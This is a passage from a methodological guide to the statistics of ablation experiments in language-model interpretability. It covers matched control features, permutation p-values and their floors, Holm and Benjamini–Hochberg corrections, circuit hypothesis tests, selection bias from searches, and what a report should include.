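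The candidates lowered their token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of the 208 layers, after correction for multiple tests. Most of the exceptions were in Gemma-3-1B, where 27 of 51 layers were significant, compared with 151 of 157 in the other models. Differences in activation strength don't explain the result. When Cho and colleagues divided the Gemma-2-2B features into quarters by activation, the candidates did more damage than their controls even in the weakest quarter. The rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 for no difference and 1 if the candidates always do more damage, ranged across dictionaries from 0.27 to 0.43 in that quarter and from 0.69 to 0.83 in the strongest.

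However, many of the effects were small. For Google's Gemma-2-2B dictionaries, the effects were significant in all 26 layers, but the median change in the token's logit was −0.0024, which reduces the token's odds by about 0.25% if the other logits stay the same. The average effect was larger, especially in the last quarter of the layers, where it reached −0.262.

The bigger weakness is that each comparison measures the logit of the candidate's own token, which an unrelated control has no particular reason to affect. Cho and colleagues estimated the token's rank by reading the edited residual stream as if the edited layer were the model's last. After a control ablation, the rank was within twice its original value in at least 99.96% of cases, and the median change in rank was zero. The median change in the final logit was at most 0.0012 in any combination. Because the controls were unlikely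 to affect this logit much, the features' larger effect is weak evidence that they are selective.

The experiment supports the claim that a feature for "Monday" affects the logit of "Monday" more than an unrelated feature of similar strength does. It doesn't test whether the feature affects "Monday" more than it affects other tokens. Suppose ablating the feature lowers every token's logit by 0.5, while ablating a control changes nothing. The feature's effect on "Monday" is then half a logit larger than the control's, but so is its effect on "river", so the difference-in-differences is zero. Lowering all the logits equally also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Measuring several unrelated tokens at the same positions would add the missing comparison with little extra compute.

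Cho and colleagues selected candidates by how closely each one's decoder direction aligned with a token's embedding, so the effect might follow from that alignment alone. To test this, they drew new controls that aligned with the same token, aiming for a cosine similarity within 0.02 of the candidate's. The candidates still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine combinations of layer and dictionary. The exception was layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, where the effect averaged −0.005 in both groups.

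This is a better null because there is some reason to expect the controls to affect the token, but close matches were scarce. When Cho and colleagues couldn't find five close matches, they used the five most closely aligned features available. The median gap in cosine similarity between candidates and controls was 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama controls had between 35% and 69% of the candidates' average effect even though they were much less aligned with the token, and closer matches might have reduced the candidates' advantage further. The evidence for Gemma is stronger. Across five layers, 315 controls were within 0.02 of their candidate's cosine similarity, and they had almost no effect on average. The candidates' advantage over these controls was significant at four of the five layers, and the fifth had only 11 such controls.

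### Two properties that predict a larger effect

Measuring general importance takes many ablations, so it would be useful to predict it from a feature's decoder direction. Noël found two properties related to the size of a feature's effect.

The last step of a language model compares the residual stream with a vector for each token to produce the logits. A feature can affect this step directly if its direction raises some tokens' logits relative to others. Noël measures this alignment with the output vocabulary as √(dᵀCd), where d is the feature's decoder direction and C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. A direction that raises every logit equally scores zero. The rank correlation between alignment and ablation effect was 0.375 in one of Google's dictionaries and 0.264 in a dictionary that Noël trained, but close to zero in untrained dictionaries.

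Noël argues that alignment is not merely a nuisance, and recommends reporting a feature's effect both with and without adjusting for it. Matching controls on alignment, or subtracting its estimated contribution, keeps a feature from getting credit for a shortcut to the output. The most influential feature Noël found fits this concern, since it promotes the letter "k" and has 12 times the effect of the next one. But only about 20 of the dictionary's 16,384 features were trivial in this way, and a sample of a few hundred is unlikely to include them. In a realistic sample of 240 features, 90% of the 20 most aligned promoted recognisable words. Adjusting for alignment there would remove real signal, since promoting a word may be what the feature does.

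The correlation between alignment and the effect also depends on the readout. In another set of measurements, it was 0.328 for KL divergence per unit of edit, but only 0.100 for whether the model's top token changed. This may be because a bigger push makes no further difference once the top token has changed. Noël notes that such changes were also rare, which would weaken the correlation anyway. Alignment also predicted the effect better in early layers (0.349) than in late ones (0.088), although features in late layers have a more direct path to the output. Noël could not explain this, so the correlation is not firm evidence that these features work through the direct path.

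The other property is having a near-duplicate. Dictionaries sometimes divide one concept among several features with similar decoder directions, and ablating one of them may leave the others to represent it. In Google's dictionary, the cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour correlated with the ablation effect at 0.220. The relationship was weak and not significant in Noël's own dictionaries, which had fewer near-duplicates. The positive sign is surprising, because removing a feature that has a substitute should do less harm. Perhaps this is because dictionaries tend to divide concepts that matter more to the model. Noël recommends reporting how similar features are to their nearest neighbours, and matching on this similarity only in dictionaries that contain near-duplicates.

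Neither property predicts general importance well enough to replace measuring it directly. Even a correlation of 0.375 accounts for only about 14% of the variance in the features' ranks, so controls matched on alignment could still differ greatly from the candidate in general importance.

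## Drawing the controls, computing the p-value and reporting the result

The properties chosen for matching define a pool of eligible controls. The researcher must still decide how many to draw, how to compute a p-value from their effects, and how to account for any search that produced the candidate.

### Drawing from the pool

The researcher should fix the pool before measuring any effects on the task, because removing controls later, when their effects look odd, can change the result. The draws should be random and distinct, and the pool should exclude the candidate. If the pool is small, the researcher can ablate every control in it.

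When each control is a set of features, the number of draws can exaggerate how varied the null is. A pool of 6 features contains only 15 different sets of 4, and any two of those sets share at least 2 features, so 100 draws mostly repeat the same few ablations. Some of the pools in Wang and colleagues' norm-matching experiment were about this small.

### The p-value and its floor

Suppose the researcher ablates B controls, and b of them have an effect at least as large as the candidate's in the direction the claim predicts. The p-value is

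p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

Ties count towards b. They are common when the readout is accuracy, since two ablations can easily flip the same number of answers.

If the candidate were just another member of the pool, its effect would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 effects. The chance that it ranks in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula for the p-value.

Many researchers use b/B instead, which is the natural estimate of the share of controls that would match the candidate. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this gives too many false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, a candidate passes under b/B if it beats all the controls or all but one. A candidate with no special role has 2 chances in 21 of doing that, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of 5%.

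The error is worse with many tests, because b/B can be exactly zero and no correction for multiple testing can change a zero. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero and remain significant at any threshold.

With the correct formula, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which a candidate gets when its effect is more extreme than every control's. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The last column of the table shows the most candidates a researcher can test, with B controls each, and still be able to get a significant result at 0.05 after this correction.

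| Controls | Smallest possible p-value | Most candidates testable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 25 |
| 1,999 | 0.0005 | 100 |

A single test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 controls, and with exactly 19 the candidate must exceed all of them. With 99, the candidate can still pass if up to 4 controls match or exceed it.

### Testing several candidates

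Testing 100 candidates with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each, so each candidate needs at least 1,999 controls. That is almost 200,000 ablations if every candidate has its own controls. Candidates with similar properties can share controls, which reduces the number of ablations. Sharing makes the tests depend on one another, but the Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence.

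Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m (where m is the number of tests), the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it always finds at least as many significant results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%, which is a weaker guarantee than Holm's.

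Suppose four candidates have p-values of 0.01, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04. Bonferroni accepts only the first, Holm accepts the first two, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all four. Holm suits a paper that makes a separate claim about each candidate, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of features for further study, where a few mistakes are tolerable. Benjamini–Hochberg can also need fewer controls. With 100 candidates and 99 controls each, Bonferroni and Holm cannot accept any candidates, but Benjamini–Hochberg can accept those that beat every control if at least 20 do.

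In Jiang's experiments, the number of controls limits how small the corrected p-values can be. Comparing a probe's direction with 500 random ones can't give a p-value below 0.002, and correcting for the eight main tests with Holm's method raises that minimum to 0.016. Jiang reports that all the corrected values were 0.02 or less, which is almost as strong a result as 500 controls allow.

### Comparing with the mean, the spread or a quantile

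Papers compare candidates with their controls in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose 100 controls lower accuracy by 3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the candidate lowers it by 3.5.

The candidate does half a point more harm than the mean control. The mean of 100 controls has a standard error of only 0.1, so the candidate is five standard errors above it, and a t-test against the mean would be highly significant. But if the controls' effects are normally distributed, about 31 of the 100 do more harm than the candidate. The standard error shrinks as the researcher adds controls, so with enough of them any candidate slightly above average would pass the t-test.

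The mean effect of the controls can also hide a few very damaging ones. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ablated eight selected attention heads in Pythia-410M on a task of identifying which of two states had more supporting reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. The difference is large, but the average would also be 0.8 if nine in ten random sets had no effect and the tenth lowered accuracy by 8 points. Reporting the largest drop among the random sets would show whether any came close to 8.2.

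The p-value formula compares the candidate with the spread of the controls. In the invented example, p is 32/101, or about 0.32, so the candidate is unremarkable. Some papers instead report how many standard deviations the candidate is from the mean of the controls. Converting that number to a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, and ablation effects are often far from normal, with a few features having very large effects.

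For example, the smallest gap in Hoang and colleagues' matched-set experiment was about four standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 draws. But they drew only 20 control sets for each comparison, so the p-value can't be below 0.048 without an assumption about the shape of the null distribution. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for all 12 comparisons would take at least 239 control sets each.

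The third approach is to test whether the candidate exceeds a stated share of the control distribution, such as 90%. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used this to test circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that supposedly perform a task. Their null hypothesis is that at most 90% of random circuits do less harm when removed than the candidate circuit does. They drew 100 random circuits, counted how many did less harm than the candidate, and applied a binomial test to the count.

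To pass the quantile test at the 0.05 level, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 controls. If the true share of controls it beats were exactly 90%, it would beat 96 or more about 2.4% of the time, and 95 or more about 5.8% of the time. The ordinary test also requires 96, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. With 1,000 controls, beating about 92% of them is enough for the quantile test, but the ordinary test still requires 95%. No candidate can pass the quantile test with fewer than 29 controls. With 20, for example, a candidate whose true share is 90% would beat all of them about 12% of the time.

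A pass is easy to interpret. It means that the candidate probably exceeds at least 90% of the controls. But this is a modest claim, because up to one random circuit in ten could do as much harm. Claiming that the candidate is in the top 1% would need at least 299 controls.

### What the circuit tests found

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small models that a compiler had built to contain a known circuit. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. One was thought to copy repeated text (induction), one to complete the list of arguments in a Python docstring, one to identify who receives an object in a sentence, and one to choose a year that comes after a given year.

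The source of the random circuits can change the result. When Shi and colleagues drew them only from connections outside the candidate circuit, removing the candidate did significantly more harm than removing a random circuit for all four circuits from trained models. When they drew random circuits of the same size from the whole model, the docstring circuit no longer passed the test. A likely reason is that circuits drawn from the whole model can contain some of the candidate's own connections. If each of those connections is essential, removing a few does about as much harm as removing them all. Controls from outside the circuit are better for testing whether the candidate's connections matter more than the rest, because they contain none of the candidate's connections.

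The method of removal also mattered. For the circuits that identify the recipient and choose a later year, Shi and colleagues replaced each removed connection's value with one from an altered prompt. Replacing every connection in the model this way did less harm than replacing only those in the circuit. This was no longer true when they set the values to zero instead. They conclude that a circuit's quality can't be judged only by how much harm removing it does.

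They also ran the opposite test, keeping only the circuit and measuring how closely it reproduced the full model. The two circuits in GPT-2, for recipients and years, reproduced it significantly more closely than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from much smaller models, beat random circuits with 30% of the connections.

Three stricter tests checked whether the circuit performs as well as the full model, whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to the full model's, and whether every connection in the circuit is needed. The two compiled circuits passed all three. Of the other four, none passed the first, and only the induction circuit passed the second. It also passed the third. The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit, which passes the third test in the main results but fails it in the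 appendix. The researchers could remove about half the connections in the years circuit and about a fifth in the recipients circuit without making either much less faithful to the model.

A circuit passes these stricter tests unless the data show a flaw, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the first two tests miss a real flaw. The second test also uses the b/B formula, and one of its p-values appears as 0.000.

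### What counts as a draw

The B in the formula is the number of different controls. With one control, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Nadaf's persona experiment has this limitation because it uses a single random subspace. Running more prompts does not lower the minimum, and neither does repeating an experiment with new training seeds if every run uses the same control.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give an example with many more outputs than controls. They pushed Qwen3-1.7B's residual stream against the directions of three features at once. In 7 of 72 completions, the model wrote meaningless codes in place of content, such as "Vc. 100+" for an ingredient quantity in a soup recipe. They then repeated this with five other sets of three features, chosen so that the push was about equally large. None of those 360 completions contained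 such codes.

The 95% confidence intervals for the two rates, 4.8 to 18.7% and 0 to 1.1%, do not overlap, which shows that the original three features differ from these five sets. But the test of whether the three features are unusual among sets of this kind has only five draws, and its p-value is 0.167.

Their control with random directions is stronger, because it used 50 of them. Each direction was tested on 48 completions, and the codes appeared in only 6 of the 2,400 total. A direction would need at least 5 completions with codes to match the original rate of 9.7%, so at most one direction matched it. The p-value is therefore at most 2/51, or 0.039. This correctly counts directions rather than completions, and it is much weaker evidence than 2,400 completions might suggest.

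If the claim is instead that an effect would also appear on other prompts, the relevant unit is the prompt, because several completions of one prompt are not independent evidence for that claim. In another of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, 96 completions came from only 8 prompts, and 8 of the completions contained certain philosophical words. Treating the completions as independent gives an interval of 4.3 to 15.6% for the share of completions with these words. Resampling whole prompts widens it to 0 to 20.8%.

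Exact copies of a prompt add even less information. Li and colleagues gave Pythia-410M sequences containing different numbers of two symbols, in four kinds of order. Three of the orders are fixed, so each pair of counts allows only one pair of prompts, and running that pair 96 times gives the same result each time. Li and colleagues therefore report no confidence intervals over prompts for those three orders.

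When a claim is about a type of model, each trained model is one observation. Jiang keeps this kind of claim separate from the ablation tests. To study how networks behave without one of their standard parts, Jiang trained networks with and without it and compared the two groups with a t-test, using eight networks against four on one task. The tests of probe directions compare directions within a single model, so they support a claim about that model only.

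### When the candidate came from a search

The rank argument assumes that the researcher did not choose the candidate for its large effect. Suppose the researcher ablates 1,000 features, picks the one with the largest effect, and compares it with 99 controls drawn from the same population. If none of these features has any special role, the largest effect overall is equally likely to belong to any of the 1,099. The chosen feature therefore has a 91% chance of having a larger effect than every control, which would give p = 0.01.

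One remedy is to select the candidate on one set of prompts and test it on another. This works fully if the features' measured effects differ only because of measurement noise. Suppose every feature's true effect is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest of 1,000 measured effects will be a little over 3 points, but the same feature's expected effect on fresh prompts is zero.

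Separate prompts help less if the features' true effects differ for reasons unrelated to the claim. Suppose these true effects also have a standard deviation of 1 point. The selected feature's effect on fresh prompts will then average about 2.3 points. The controls' measured effects have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the selected feature will exceed about 95% of them.

The comparison is fairer if the controls are also selected by a search. If the candidate is the best of 50 features, each draw from the null can be the best of 50 matched controls. This needs a large pool, because 99 draws without overlap use 4,950 controls.

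The other remedy is to shuffle the labels and repeat the search:

1. Run the whole search on the real data and record the winner's score.
2. Shuffle the labels that the search relies on, such as which prompts belong to the task.
3. Repeat every step of the search on the shuffled data, including any shortlisting, and record the new winner's score.
4. Do this B times and count how many shuffled winners score at least as high as the real one.
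5. Compute (b + 1)/(B + 1).

Repeating only the last step would be a mistake, because the shuffled runs would not have the same chance of selecting a feature that scores well by luck. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis and the shuffles are all effectively different from one another and from the original. If shuffles can repeat, Phipson and Smyth show that the formula gives a slightly larger p-value than the exact one, which makes the test conservative.

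Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this kind of test on the search that produced their features. They collected completions in which Qwen3-1.7B answered open-ended questions with philosophical vocabulary, and completions of practical requests such as recipes. For each feature in a dictionary of about 32,000, they computed the difference in mean activation between the two groups. The largest difference was 31.55. They then reassigned the completions to groups at random 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These 200 values averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55, so p is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

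Comparing the largest real difference with the largest shuffled differences accounts for the search over 32,000 features. This tests the selection step and shows that at least one feature is more active in one group than chance would explain. It doesn't show that the model depends on that feature, which ablation would test. The feature with the largest difference ranked only 15th on the score used to choose features, but the top-ranked feature's difference of 11.87 is still far above the shuffled values.

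Shuffling individual completions probably made the test easier to pass. The completions came from 20 open-ended prompts and 20 practical ones, and completions from the same prompt resemble each other. Spreading them across both groups cancels out differences between prompts as well as the difference being tested. Shuffling whole prompts would have preserved the differences between prompts and given a wider null distribution.

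Li and colleagues went further and included interventions in the search. Their search looks for attention heads in Pythia-410M that carry the effect of the symbol counts on the model's preference between two answer words. It ranks all 384 heads, tests the top 192 individually, keeps 48, and builds a set of at most 12 from those. The score depends on both how much of this effect disappears when they ablate the heads and how well they can recreate it by inserting the heads' outputs from a run with the other count.

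To build the null, they paired each high-count prompt with a low-count one, randomly swapped the labels within each pair, and repeated the entire search on the swapped data 99 times. The search on the real labels scored 2.69 and no search on swapped labels scored as high, so p = 0.01, the smallest value 99 trials allow. They note that the true chance of a swapped-label search scoring that high could be as much as 3.7%, the upper end of its 95% interval. They could run the test for only one of the four orders, because the other three had fewer than the required eight different pairs.

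This null accounts for the search, but it does not show that the chosen heads are better than others. The score can never exceed the size of the count effect in the data. Swapping labels at random nearly eliminates that effect, so the shuffled searches could not have scored close to 2.69. A search therefore passes if the count effect is clear and the search captures most of it. A claim about these particular heads still needs the comparison with random heads from the same layers. A study of dictionary features would need both comparisons for the same reason.

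### Results that disappear with more text

None of these p-values accounts for the collection of text being small or unrepresentative. Noël reports withdrawing five claims and rejecting two further explanations during one project. Every mechanism that had held on 96 sequences of text failed on 384, even though each result had been statistically significant, had held in subsets of the data, and had a plausible explanation.

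Subsets of one small collection share its peculiarities, which may be why they offered so little protection. Drawing more controls wouldn't have helped, because those controls would have been measured on the same text. Noël kept the results that held at every size tested, up to 1,536 sequences, and recommends treating any result from a single collection as provisional. A researcher can follow this advice with modest extra computation by repeating only the final comparison on several times as much text.

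The features have to stay the same when the text changes. At one stage, Noël compared results from two collections that had only 7 of 240 features in common and attributed the difference to the amount of text. The code now blocks comparisons between results that share fewer than 80% of their features.

### What to report

Published papers often omit details that a reader needs to judge an ablation result. Noël reviewed five that ablate single features and found that most stated neither the tokens at which they measured the effects nor whether they adjusted for edit size. (The researchers may have made these choices carefully without describing them.)

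The table lists what a report should contain, with an invented example for a feature that responds to digits.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ablating the feature harms arithmetic more than ablating features that are equally common in ordinary text and have equally large edits when they fire |
| Control pool | 1,400 features from the same dictionary that fire on at least 10% of the arithmetic prompts, of which 260 meet the matching criteria |
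| Matched properties and tolerance | Firing frequency on web text and mean edit size at firing tokens, each within 20% of the candidate's |
| Balance achieved | Frequency is 2.0% for the candidate and 1.9% for the average control; edit size is 12.0 and 11.7 |
| Controls that fired | All of them; the median control fired at 3% of arithmetic tokens, and the candidate at 40% |
| Number of draws | 199 different features, drawn at random from the 260 |
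| Edit sizes | Averaged over all edited tokens, the norm removed is 4.8 for the candidate and 0.4 for the controls |
| Positions | Edits at every token except the first, with loss averaged over the same tokens |
| Raw effects | The candidate adds 0.096 to the loss; the controls add 0.005 on average and 0.081 at most, so p = 0.005 |
| Correction used | Holm's method for five candidates, all selected on separate prompts; the corrected p-value is 0.025 |

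In this example, the candidate's edit is as large as the controls' edits at the tokens where it fires, but 12 times as large averaged over all tokens, because it fires more often on arithmetic. That difference is acceptable for the claim tested here, but a reader interested in a different claim may not want to allow it. Publishing the effect, firing frequency and edit size of every control lets that reader choose a stricter null and recompute the p-value without rerunning the model.
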